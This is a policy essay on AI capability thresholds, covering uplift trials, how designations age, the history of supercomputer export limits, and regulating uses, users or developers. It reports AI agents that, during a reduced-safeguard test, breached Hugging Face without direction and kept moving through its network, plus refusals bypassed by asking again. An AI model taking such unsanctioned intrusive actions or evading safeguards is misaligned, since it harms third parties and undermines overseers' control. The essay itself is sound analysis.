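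In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience access to a fully equipped laboratory for eight weeks. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which ran without their safety classifiers. The other 76 had only the internet. Participants received goals but no biology teaching or instructions, and had to work out which materials to request from a list that included irrelevant ones. The people who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

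The main measure was how many participants completed three tasks that together simulate building a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus that carried a gene for a fluorescent protein. Four of the 77 participants with access to AI models completed all three tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without access (6.6%).

The models did seem to help with parts of the work. In the cell task, 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, and the group with models finished about six days earlier. Participants with models were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers combined the results of all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that access to language models makes success at a typical task of this kind about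 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

The trial was too small to rule out a large effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, but few participants finished. They calculated that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the rate from 6.6% to about 12%. At that starting rate, a trial would need more than 500 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate.

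### What the trial means for a biology threshold

The trial comes close to testing OpenAI's High threshold directly, since half the participants were studying or had studied biological subjects, and the control group had the internet without chatbots, much as a novice did in 2021. If "meaningful" help meant multiplying a novice's chances by five, the combined estimate would rule out that much help for these models, tasks and participants. If it meant doubling them, the trial couldn't show whether the models had crossed the threshold.

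The trial therefore doesn't show that AI companies were wrong to take precautions. It could not rule out a doubling, and it included Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had released with stricter safeguards after the ten kinds of test that its *System card* (2025) describes.

There are also good reasons not to apply the result to newer models. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. The original analysis counted 56 people in the group with models as having requested the right pieces of DNA, but only 12 assembled them correctly, so laboratory skill looked like the main obstacle. Many of the 56 had asked for several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used the right pieces with the right method, so the success rate at the hands-on step may have been as high as 41% rather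 than 21%.

SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, which did this analysis together, concluded that much of the failure came from bad advice. They found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, so a new trial might show a larger effect. The researchers acknowledge that the 41% is an upper estimate, because the people who used the wrong pieces might have failed at the next step anyway.

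Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest ways to misuse biology need only basic laboratory skills, so security experts should not count on inexperience to stop people.

AISI's own studies point to larger effects. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a feasible procedure for recreating a virus when they had AI as when they had only the internet. This is compatible with the trial by Hong and colleagues, because writing a workable procedure is different from carrying it out. But a regulator could get a figure of 1.4 or nearly 5 for roughly the same danger, depending on which part of the work it measured.

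Inferring harm from uplift adds more uncertainty. The trial didn't test whether participants could obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the steps into one project. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters expected the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak to be twice as high if a future trial found a fivefold uplift. If they are right, harm rises much more slowly than uplift. But the forecasters had also predicted success rates of 12% and 27% in the trial, far above the results, so their estimate for an event as rare as an outbreak deserves caution.

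### Safety margins

The usual response to this uncertainty is to act before a test result reaches the dangerous level, as Google DeepMind does with its early-warning evaluations.

A regulator can calculate how much margin to allow for chance variation. Suppose a model counts as dangerous if it can finish "The Last Ones" more than half the time. The rule could put a model in the category unless the whole 95% confidence interval for its success rate is below 50%. Two successes in ten runs would then put the model in the category, since the upper limit is about 56%. With 30 successes in 100 runs, the interval is about 21% to 40%, and the model stays out. A developer that thinks its model is harmless would have a reason to pay for more tests, so the cost would fall on the company that wants to release it.

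Nobody has a formula like this for elicitation. The two Astra scores were 37 points apart, and METR's highest estimate for Sol was more than 20 times its lowest. A margin wide enough to cover such gaps would also catch many harmless models, and a regulator can't know beforehand how wide it must be.

### A second set of testers

Using several evaluators helps with elicitation because one team may find a method that another missed. A regulator should then act on the highest well-documented result rather than the average. If one team gets the model to break into the mock network, the model has that capability even if two other teams fail to elicit it.

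If several teams fail to find a dangerous capability, that is weaker evidence of its absence than it looks, because they may share the same problem. They may all use the same tests, which have become too easy for the model, or have the same restricted access, or the model may recognise all their tests. Teams also tend to have little time. SecureBio had GPT-5.5 for about a week.

Independence is another problem. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post about Sol. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result. But it also says that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on confidential information, and that the public shouldn't treat the evaluation as formal oversight. A government that distrusts OpenAI or its home country would probably want a more independent evaluation.

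### Precaution and timing

Another response is to treat a model as dangerous when nobody can show that it isn't, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done several times. This approach still requires judgment. In June 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5 had not reached the company's higher biological threshold, CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. A stricter company might have concluded from the same evidence that the model had reached the threshold.

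Careful trials also take much longer than developers usually wait before releasing a model. A four-person team worked on the biology trial for over a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. AISI commissioned a 157-person trial of how much AI helps less skilled attackers with cyber operations, and it ran from September 2025 to January 2026, according to RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*.

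The organiser who wrote for METR proposes large trials about twice a year, each covering several models, with quicker tests for every release in between. The trials would show how far the quick tests can be trusted. The biology trial cost $1.9 million, less than one well-known set of biology questions cost, so money is not the main obstacle. The organiser also wants companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, because safeguards take months to build.

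The proposal works only for releases that a company can reverse. If a trial finds a closed model more dangerous than expected, its developer can tighten the safeguards the same day. The developer of an open-weight model can't do this after release, so regulators would need the trial's results beforehand.

### Statements that tests can support

A rule is easier to defend if it rests on the kinds of statement that tests can establish.

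| Statement | Can tests support it? |
| --- | --- |
| The model finished this attack in 3 of 10 runs, with these tools and no defenders. | Yes, if the testers publish enough detail for others to repeat the test. |
| The model can carry out an attack like this one. | Yes, once somebody has checked that the successes were genuine. |
| The newer version is better than the old one. | Sometimes, with the same set-up and dozens of runs of each. |
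| The model succeeds less than 1% of the time. | Only for one task and set-up, after about 300 failures in a row, and only if the model was trying. |
| The model lacks the capability. | No. Tests can show only that it failed despite a given amount of effort. |
| The model doubles a novice's chance of making a virus. | Not yet. The largest trial was too small. |
| The model poses a serious risk to public safety. | Not by themselves. This also depends on attackers, defences and how much risk is acceptable. |

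The 2023 US definition required a statement of the last kind, as most company thresholds still do. Under a more measurable rule, a developer's duties might begin as soon as any qualified tester documents that the model has succeeded at a published type of task. To end them, the developer would have to report a set number of failures by the model, with its safeguards removed and at least the computing budget that a serious attacker could afford. Two testers who distrusted each other could check both conditions. They could still disagree about whether the tasks were the right ones, and a developer would have an incentive to train its model to fail them.

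## Does a designation stay correct after the model has been tested?

A test measures what a model can do at the time, with the tools and software the testers had. A designation based on that result can be wrong a year later, even if it was right when it was made. The model may gain ability, or other models may improve so much that the threshold no longer separates exceptional models from ordinary ones. The targets may also change, so that the same ability does more or less harm.

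### Ability added after the test

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed techniques applied to a model after its main training run, such as giving it a web browser, showing it worked examples, and having it produce many answers and choose the best. To compare gains on different tests, they asked how much more training compute a model would have needed to do equally well without the technique. They call this ratio the compute-equivalent gain.

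Toolformer, for example, is a language model with 6.7 billion parameters that its developers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. On tests of factual knowledge and mathematics, it beat GPT-3, which had used about 20 times as much training compute. The fine-tuning therefore improved its results on those tests by more than a 20-fold increase in training compute would have, and it used only about 0.1% as much compute as the original training.

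Most of the techniques had a gain above 5, and fine-tuning typically took less than 1% of the original compute. The researchers cite an estimate that the compute for GPT-4 cost about $50 million. On that basis, 1% would cost $500,000, and the cheapest cases, at 0.01%, would cost $5,000. Many more organisations could afford to improve such a model than the few that could train one.

The study included no new experiments and relied on other papers, which tend to describe techniques that worked. The gains varied greatly by subject. Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text, combined with a vote among many answers, gave a gain of more than 6 on two science and engineering tests and more than 2,000 on two mathematics tests. None of the tests in the main comparison measured hacking or help with weapons.

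Many of these techniques are now standard. A developer that tests a model in 2026 will normally give it tools and let it reason step by step, so the test already captures much of what the 2023 review describes, but it cannot include techniques invented later.

Models can gain ability after their first test. AISI concluded from the stronger results of the later Claude Mythos Preview checkpoint that notable jumps in ability don't always require a new model release. A new harness, the software around the model, can have the same effect, as GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 suggest. If the better harness had appeared six months after the test, any designation would have rested on the lower score until someone retested Astra.

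Falling prices can also make a designation outdated, because they let attackers run a model for longer. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that one full run of the institute's 32-step mock attack, at advertised prices, costs roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.6. Two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, cost an estimated $46 and $1.19. At those prices, $1,000 would buy 11 runs with Claude, 21 with GLM and 840 with DeepSeek. The DeepSeek model got less far into the attack, so its low price alone doesn't make it the most dangerous of the three. But a test with a fixed budget becomes less informative if the model's price later falls, and AISI finds that recent models benefit disproportionately from bigger budgets.

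Davidson and colleagues suggest a "safety buffer", in which protective measures start below the level of ability currently thought dangerous. Nobody knows how large the buffer should be. A technique that has the same effect as 6 times the compute in one subject and 2,000 times in another would need very different buffers, and a regulator would have to choose them before anyone had measured the gain for hacking.

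### When the weights are public

When somebody discovers a new ability in an open-weight model, the developer can't withdraw the model, and the existing safeguards are weak. Filters usually run on the developer's servers, so someone with a private copy can leave them out. Refusal training changes the weights, but anyone with the weights can often reverse it with more training.

DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused one of AISI's cyber tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the safeguards of Kimi K3, another Chinese open-weight model, did not block exploit development or offensive cyber operations in a joint test by the British and American AI institutes.

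A regulator could still put an open-weight model in a category after its release, but most of the usual duties would no longer have any effect. A mistaken decision to hold a model back is easy to reverse, but publication is permanent, so the safety margin should be wider for a model whose developer plans to publish the weights. Before release, testers should also try what outsiders will try, such as fine-tuning the model on examples of working attacks. A rule that depends on the compute used for a modification, like the EU's one-third test, would miss most such changes.

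Open weights have one advantage for stability. A hospital that downloads a model keeps the version it tested, while the provider of a closed model can change or retire that model.

### Fixed and relative thresholds

A model that never changes can still end up on the wrong side of a threshold because other models improve. AISI measures this improvement by how long an expert would need to do the cyber tasks that models complete 80% of the time. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached about 16 minutes within AISI's usual token limit. In February 2026, AISI estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, which works out to growth by a factor of about 5.9 per year.

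Only three months earlier, AISI had estimated a doubling time of eight months. The difference matters a lot to a regulator deciding how often to review a threshold.

| Time between reviews | Growth in task length if it doubles every 8 months | Growth if it doubles every 4.7 months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 months | 1.3 times | 1.6 times |
| 6 months | 1.7 times | 2.4 times |
| 12 months | 2.8 times | 5.9 times |
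| 24 months | 8 times | 34 times |

Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, and AISI doesn't know whether this was an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. The table shows how quickly a measurement goes out of date, but not how quickly danger grows, because a task that takes six times as long isn't six times as dangerous.

Suppose a regulator had set a fixed threshold at tasks that take an expert one hour, when the best models could manage only 16-minute tasks. The best models would have reached the threshold in about 15 months on the slower trend, or about nine on the faster one. A year after that, on the faster trend, they would be managing tasks of nearly six hours. The threshold would then cover every new model near the frontier, and probably many cheap ones, so officials could not use it to decide which to examine first.

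A relative threshold, such as the EU's definition or Hooker's yearly percentile, keeps the category small, but it removes models from the category that can still do everything they could before.

### The supercomputer limits

The United States has already had to manage an ageing threshold of this kind, for exports of powerful computers, which are useful for designing weapons and aircraft and for forecasting the weather. During the 1990s, exporters needed a licence to sell a computer to countries such as China and Russia if its theoretical speed was above a limit, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006) describe how the limit changed in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a report for Congress.

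| Date of the change | Limit for sales to countries such as China and Russia (MTOPS) |
| --- | --- |
| 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| 1996 | 2,000 for military buyers, 7,000 for civilian ones |
| July 1999 | 6,500 for military buyers, 12,300 for civilian ones |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit rose almost a thousandfold in ten years, doubling about once a year. A limit that kept pace with AISI's trend of doubling every 4.7 months would rise as much in less than four years.

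Officials had to raise the 1992 limit of 195 MTOPS, which would otherwise have covered ordinary office computers. By 2004, most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, or 30 to 60 times that limit.

Congress worried that presidents were raising the limit without considering the military consequences. In 1997 it passed a law requiring the president to report, before each change, on whether other countries could supply such computers, what military uses the new level would allow, and how those uses would affect American security. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the reports the president submitted in 2000.

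GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) found the reports inadequate. Officials had chosen 28,000 MTOPS as the new limit because manufacturers expected a machine of 26,000 to be widely available early the next year. A study for the Defense and Commerce Departments had identified 172 military applications that ran on computers up to the new limit, including 47 that ran on machines above the previous civilian limit of 20,000 MTOPS. The president's August report mentioned 22 of the 172 and did not assess what any of them would mean for American security.

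In practice, the limit had come to be set just above the performance of computers about to reach the mass market. A 25,000 MTOPS computer was as useful to a weapons designer in September 2000 as it had been in July, but an exporter no longer needed a licence to sell it to China. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) found that the justification for the increase to 190,000 MTOPS also focused on availability.

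There is a good argument for letting controls follow the market, since a licence requirement can't keep people from buying what other suppliers will sell them. But the government has to show that those alternatives exist. GAO's *Export Controls*, testimony that summarised a 1998 report, disputed that they did for computers above 2,000 MTOPS. It found that foreign suppliers did not offer countries like China and Russia unrestricted access to such machines, and American manufacturers reported no lost sales there to foreign competition.

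Buyers could also add computing power after the sale by linking ordinary computers that needed no licence into clusters. By 1999 clusters had reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the August 2000 limit. Analysts at Lawrence Livermore, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, warned that ignoring clusters led to "a false sense of security". Clusters were harder to operate than to build, so they didn't replace supercomputers for everyone. An AI developer could face a similar problem if a user ran many copies of a weaker model under software that divided a large attack among them.

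GAO reported in December 2000 that government experts and the computer industry considered MTOPS outdated and invalid as a basis for licences. The government didn't replace it until April 2006. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that the old formula gave credit for simple calculations that cheap chips performed for sound and video, which overstated the chips' scientific power by up to a factor of two.

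The new formula counted only high-precision arithmetic. It multiplied a computer's peak speed by 0.9 if the computer used vector processors, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once, and by 0.3 if it did not. The new limit was 0.75 trillion weighted operations per second, so a vector supercomputer would reach it at about 0.83 trillion operations per second and a computer made of ordinary chips at 2.5 trillion.

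The same rule corrected a 500 MTOPS limit in one provision, which officials had overlooked each time they raised the main limit. Another control still started at 6 MTOPS, about the speed of Intel's 386, a chip from the 1980s. The bureau converted that threshold to the new unit and kept it.

Some critics wanted no numerical limit at all. McLoughlin and Fergusson quote the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, as saying that no single parameter adequately measured computer performance. President Clinton supported ending the controls in January 2001 because he saw no meaningful standard for them, but the law required him to keep them. Supporters of MTOPS answered that officials could adjust it and that an imperfect shared measure was better than none.

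### What a restriction on one model buys

How dangerous a capability is also depends on how well its targets are defended. Suppose a 2026 model can take over a mock hospital network that a regulator built that year. Two years later, most hospitals have patched the flaws the model exploits and installed better monitoring. The model still takes over the mock network every time, so it keeps its score and its category, although it can now do less harm.

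The regulator could rebuild the test network to match current defences, much as AISI is adding active defenders to its tests. But hospitals don't all patch at the same speed. If the new test reflects a typical hospital, a model might lose its designation while it still threatens small hospitals with old software. Patches also fix only the flaws that somebody has found, and a capable model may find others. Patching will reduce the danger from such a model for long only if defenders search for flaws at least as well as attackers do.

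A restriction also becomes less useful once attackers can get the same ability elsewhere. Restricting one model achieves very little if a rival sells an equally capable closed model without restrictions. Anthropic made this point in arguing against the suspension of Fable 5.

Restricting every strong closed model gains about as much time as open-weight developers need to catch up. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had been four months behind the best closed ones on average since January, on an index of general ability. AISI puts the gap on cyber tasks at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The open-weight model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on 70 short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On the 32-step mock attack, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, nearly seven months older.

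AISI treats the lag as preparation time for defenders. If a government let only vetted defenders use a powerful closed model from its release, a hospital's security team would have perhaps four to seven months to find and fix flaws with it before criminals could download something similar. After that, the restriction would mainly burden people who obey it. A yearly review might come too late, because a model restricted in January could have a free equivalent by summer.

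However, the average lag may understate the value of restricting the strongest models. The closed models that GLM-5.2 matched came out before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and AISI says its result doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the jump those two made. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but still trailed the leading American models by a wide margin on offensive cyber tasks.

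Other estimates point to a longer lag. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimates a lag of six to seven months for cyber ability in October 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the lag is almost twice what public benchmarks show, which would raise Epoch AI's four-month estimate to nearly eight. Even eight months is a short time for a hospital to replace old equipment.

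### Reviews, re-tests and expiry dates

The rule should base the time between reviews on how fast models are improving. If task length at the frontier keeps doubling every 4.7 months, it will grow by a factor of 2.4 between six-monthly reviews, so the threshold needs at least that much margin. The regulator should also bring a review forward when a model beats the trend, as Mythos Preview did.

The 1997 law on computer exports is a good model for a review because its three questions covered the alternatives, the dangerous uses and the harm. GAO criticized officials for answering the question about alternatives and largely neglecting the other two. An AI regulator that considered only whether open models had caught up would make the same mistake. It would raise the threshold every few months without examining what attackers could do with models below it.

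The law's procedure was too slow for the technology. President Clinton announced a higher limit for advance notice of exports on 1 February 2000, and it took effect on 14 August. He announced the next one 16 days later. Congress afterwards shortened the waiting period to 60 days. But the wait gave legislators a chance to examine the reasons for a change, and they would lose that chance if an agency could change a number overnight. A reasonable compromise would let the agency act quickly if it publishes its answers to all three questions at the same time.

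The developer has to test a model again after a material change, such as a new checkpoint, new tools, a much larger computing budget or fine-tuning in a dangerous subject. Reviewing the threshold won't show whether a particular model has changed. A regulator should define "material" by the likely effect on ability, because an inexpensive change can increase it a lot. Computing costs are not a serious obstacle, since ten more runs of AISI's mock attack with Claude Opus 4.6 would cost about $850, plus staff time. The developer should also re-test at fixed intervals, because it won't know about everything that users build around its model.

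Expiry dates are most useful for findings that a model falls below the threshold. Once testers have documented that a model can break into a network, that finding stays true for as long as the weights exist, but a failure to find the ability becomes weaker evidence as new tools appear and prices fall. A clearance could therefore lapse after six months, or after any material change, unless the developer tests the model again. A designation would stay in force until somebody showed that better defences or equally capable alternatives had made it pointless.

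An expiry date on the threshold would force officials to justify the number or change it, and might have exposed the forgotten 500 MTOPS limit years earlier. But if officials missed the deadline, every model in the category would immediately become unregulated. It would be safer to keep the old number in force until officials replace it. Some ordinary models might stay covered for a while, but their developers would have reason to push for a change.

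## Would it be better to regulate uses, users or developers?

A legislature could avoid much of the work of re-testing models and reviewing thresholds by regulating something other than capability. It could punish harmful uses, limit access to trusted users, or put duties on the large companies that build the models. All three approaches already exist in some form, as do rules based on purpose.

### The case for punishing harmful acts

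The best-known argument for focusing on uses is Normal Tech's *AI safety is not a model property*, a 2024 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They argue that whether a model's output does harm depends mostly on context that the model doesn't have. Their main example is phishing, in which an attacker sends an email that tricks someone into opening a malicious link or attachment. The email may mention only an urgent deadline, and the attacker never has to show the model the malicious web page or attachment. So a model can't reliably refuse to write phishing emails without also refusing to write ordinary ones.

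Most of what a would-be bioterrorist would ask about is ordinary synthetic biology, so a model would have to refuse all bioengineering requests to guarantee that it never helped one. Similarly, a propagandist can ask for accurate summaries of true news stories and add the misleading framing later.

Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defences to be outside the model, where attackers use its output. Email scanners and lists of malicious addresses can stop a phishing email whether a person or a model wrote it. They also want anyone who hosts a model to monitor accounts and report misuse. An investigator who can review hundreds of requests from one account has much more information than a model judging a single request.

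The legal version of this view is that existing law, such as the statutes on fraud and computer intrusion, should punish harmful acts. These laws need no capability threshold, so they don't go out of date when models improve, and they leave a hospital's security team free to use the best model it can get.

Rules that try to govern uses in advance are less simple. HB 1709, a Texas bill, would have required risk management plans and impact assessments for AI systems that materially affect decisions about jobs, loans and similar matters. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that a firm advertising a job on social media might have needed both, because the site's algorithm decides who sees the advert. A use-based law can therefore burden far more people than a rule for a handful of AI developers.

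### Where the argument from context stops

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is mainly about misuse, and they think its argument applies less strongly to accidents and to reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in a way its developers didn't intend. They also make exceptions for a few outputs that are harmful however they are used, such as sexual images of children. Cullen (2024) replies in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that it sometimes makes sense to intervene at the model and sometimes later, and that blanket statements against either don't help.

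The essay is also about whether a model is safe, while a capability rule depends on what the model can do. A model's ability to write working attack code doesn't depend on who is asking. Narayanan and Kapoor want red-teaming to give early warning of what attackers could do with the best models, such as automating an attack from the first research on a victim to hiding the evidence. AISI now tests for much of this on mock networks. The dispute is therefore mostly about what to do about a worrying result. Narayanan and Kapoor would use it to prepare defences, whereas designation would also put duties on the developer.

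Punishment works reasonably well when the harm is limited and the authorities can find the offender, as when a court makes a fraudster repay the money. But a court can't undo an epidemic, and the threat of prison does little to deter a terrorist who expects to die or a ransomware gang in a country that won't extradite its members to the United States. To prevent harms like these, the authorities have to act beforehand, when they can look only at what the model can do, who has it and how its developer handles it.

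The argument from context is persuasive for most misuse, including nearly all phishing and fraud. It is much weaker for the few irreversible harms, which capability thresholds usually target.

### An attack that nobody ordered

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test. The agents used a malicious dataset to exploit two weaknesses in Hugging Face's data-processing system, then gained wider privileges and moved through its internal network.

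Underhill (2026) reports in *OpenAI Reveals How AI Agents Breached Hugging Face* that most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. In its own account, OpenAI describes "dangerous actions that no human directed".

A rule about purpose would have allowed the test, since finding out how well a model can hack is a legitimate purpose, and so would a rule about users, because the users were OpenAI's own staff. US computer crime law applies to people who gain unauthorised access knowingly or intentionally, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended this. Hugging Face could still argue in a civil suit that OpenAI had been careless, since Ball and Ramakrishnan note that developers already have a duty to take reasonable care. But a lawsuit comes after the damage, and the developer holds most of the evidence.

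A capability rule would have covered the internal model only if it applied before release, and would have helped only if it required strong containment during testing. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development for models at its Critical level, but the company did not classify any model as Critical until September.

Much of what went wrong in the Hugging Face breach was procedural. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on 27 June a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity. Responders traced it to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network, and on-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. A rule about the company's procedures might specify when employees should stop an experiment, which a test score can't do.

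### Vetted users

Vetting makes more sense when the danger comes from outsiders. Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak offer the strongest cyber functions only to vetted organisations. Vetting provides some of the context that a request lacks, so an approved hospital can get help that a cautious public version would refuse.

These programmes usually start from a finding about what a model can do, then apply restrictions according to who the user is. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos 5 because of what it could do in cyberattacks, and OpenAI had placed GPT-6 Astra at its Critical cyber level. Without tests, the companies wouldn't know which functions to hold back.

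Vetting can leave out defenders it is supposed to help. A small hospital with old software and no security staff may never apply, although it needs the help more than a large bank does. A vetted organisation can also employ a dishonest person or lose a password. Vetting does not work for open-weight models, because nobody has to ask for access.

### Headquarters as the test

Governments can also sort users by nationality. American rules already required licences for advanced chips going to companies headquartered in China, and BIS (2026) says this headquarters test is older than the AI Diffusion Rule. But Chinese companies could still rent the same chips in another country's data centre. On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department released a rule to close that gap, and it took effect three days later.

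Under the rule, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to certain foreign companies. These companies, or their ultimate parents, have their headquarters in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of computing power used in export rules. The Vanguard USA (2026) puts this at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in an online shop.

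This rule is also based on capability, but of the chip rather than the model. It affects training much more than use. If an H100 achieves half its peak speed, as the European Commission assumes in its example, a company that stayed within the limit by using 750 at one site would need about 312 days to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations. The same chips would finish the imaginary search of 5,000 program files for flaws, which took 5 × 10^21 operations, in just under four hours.

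A customer's headquarters is easier to check than its intentions, but the check is not always easy. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the rule also covers a customer that trains or provides models on behalf of a restricted company, so a supplier has to find out whom the data centre's customers are working for. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that if a data centre doesn't provide enough information, the exporter must treat this as a warning sign and resolve it before going ahead. Chips that are already installed may need a new authorisation if the data centre changes whom it serves.

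Judgments about users also go out of date. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that by May the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 advanced chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. None of the chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia says it has since stopped shipping its H200 chip to China. But the Pentagon now lists both Tencent and Alibaba as Chinese military companies, so a list of trusted users needs reviews just as a threshold does.

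It is also unclear whether the department has the power to make this rule. BIS had previously advised that its regulations did not cover providing computing power as a service, and had supported a bill to extend its authority, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

### Regulating the company

Dean Ball, who later joined the White House science office, and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan would make the developer the main target of regulation. Their sample wording would cover any company that spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one, though they say the figure is only illustrative. They estimate that five to ten American firms build frontier systems.

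One argument for regulating developers is that companies change more slowly than models. OpenAI's o1-mini beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics in 2024, although it was almost certainly trained with less than 10^26 operations. A test based on a developer's spending would still have covered OpenAI.

They also point to dangers that have little to do with the properties of any one model. A foreign government might steal an important algorithm, an insider might sabotage safety systems, or a company might quietly abolish an internal check. Two models might also be dangerous only together, for example if one is a skilled autonomous agent and the other is otherwise weak but can supply unpublished facts about pathogens.

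Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks than drug makers, since they keep changing and running the systems they sell. What a drug maker does after a pill ships usually doesn't make the pill riskier, so regulators can approve the product. But a bank's products can become dangerous overnight if its internal processes fail, so regulators supervise the bank.

A company-based rule doesn't need a definition of a new model either. A developer could report, at regular intervals, any major new abilities in the models it is training, storing or deploying. The regulator would not have to determine, as the European Commission does, whether a modification used more than a third of the original compute.

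A serious objection to capability triggers is that they give developers a reason not to look for dangerous abilities, since finding one brings new legal duties. Government testing would reduce this problem, but the current American process is voluntary. A trigger based on a developer's spending avoids the problem when determining who is covered, but the problem may return if the law then attaches heavy duties to what the developer finds.

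Ball and Ramakrishnan consider two objections to their proposal. The first is that a company might divide its spending among subsidiaries to stay below the limit. They answer that banking and labour law already have ways to treat related firms as one, and that evasion would be obvious among so few companies. The second is that dangerous abilities may spread to developers far behind the frontier. They admit that they "do not have any very good answer" to this.

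That case may arise soon for cyberattacks, where open-weight models trail closed ones by only months. A group that trained an open-weight model to write malware would fall far below a $1 billion limit. A capability rule would at least cover its model, although officials would still have to find it.

### Three state laws

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, counts three states with laws on frontier safety frameworks. These laws use both training compute and developer size as criteria.

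California's SB 53 sets a compute threshold of 10^26 operations and reserves its heavier duties, including publishing a safety framework, for developers that also have more than $500 million in revenue. New York's legislature first passed the RAISE Act with a threshold of $100 million in compute costs, then amended it to follow California's approach. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 also combines compute with developer size. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) notes that Illinois requires safety audits.

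California's heavier duties would not apply to a start-up with $50 million in revenue that trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, however dangerous the model was. They also would not apply to a company with $20 billion in revenue whose largest model was trained with 8 × 10^25 operations. The revenue test exempts small firms and the compute test exempts large firms that don't build frontier models, but neither depends on what the model can do.

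Once a company is covered, the laws can regulate its behaviour as a whole. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider combining a compute trigger with duties on the company a sensible intermediate step.

The duties still depend on a judgment about what is dangerous, and the developer mostly makes that judgment. According to ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risks. ARI is campaigning for a federal law, but its criticism fits California's approach, in which companies write their own frameworks. Regulating developers therefore still requires capability thresholds, but companies set them in their own frameworks and can change them.

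Some federal proposals would go further. Lau and colleagues describe a redraft of the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, that would add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement. These duties could apply to a model that never leaves the company. Lawfare discusses a self-regulatory body whose rules would legally bind all frontier developers, subject to appeal to a supervising agency and then the courts. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, cites a similar body for American securities firms as an example of regulation that keeps pace with an industry.

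### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the administration's new name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

- The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and makes sure that they don't hack into systems in unintended ways.
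- An internal team checks that these controls work.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them too.
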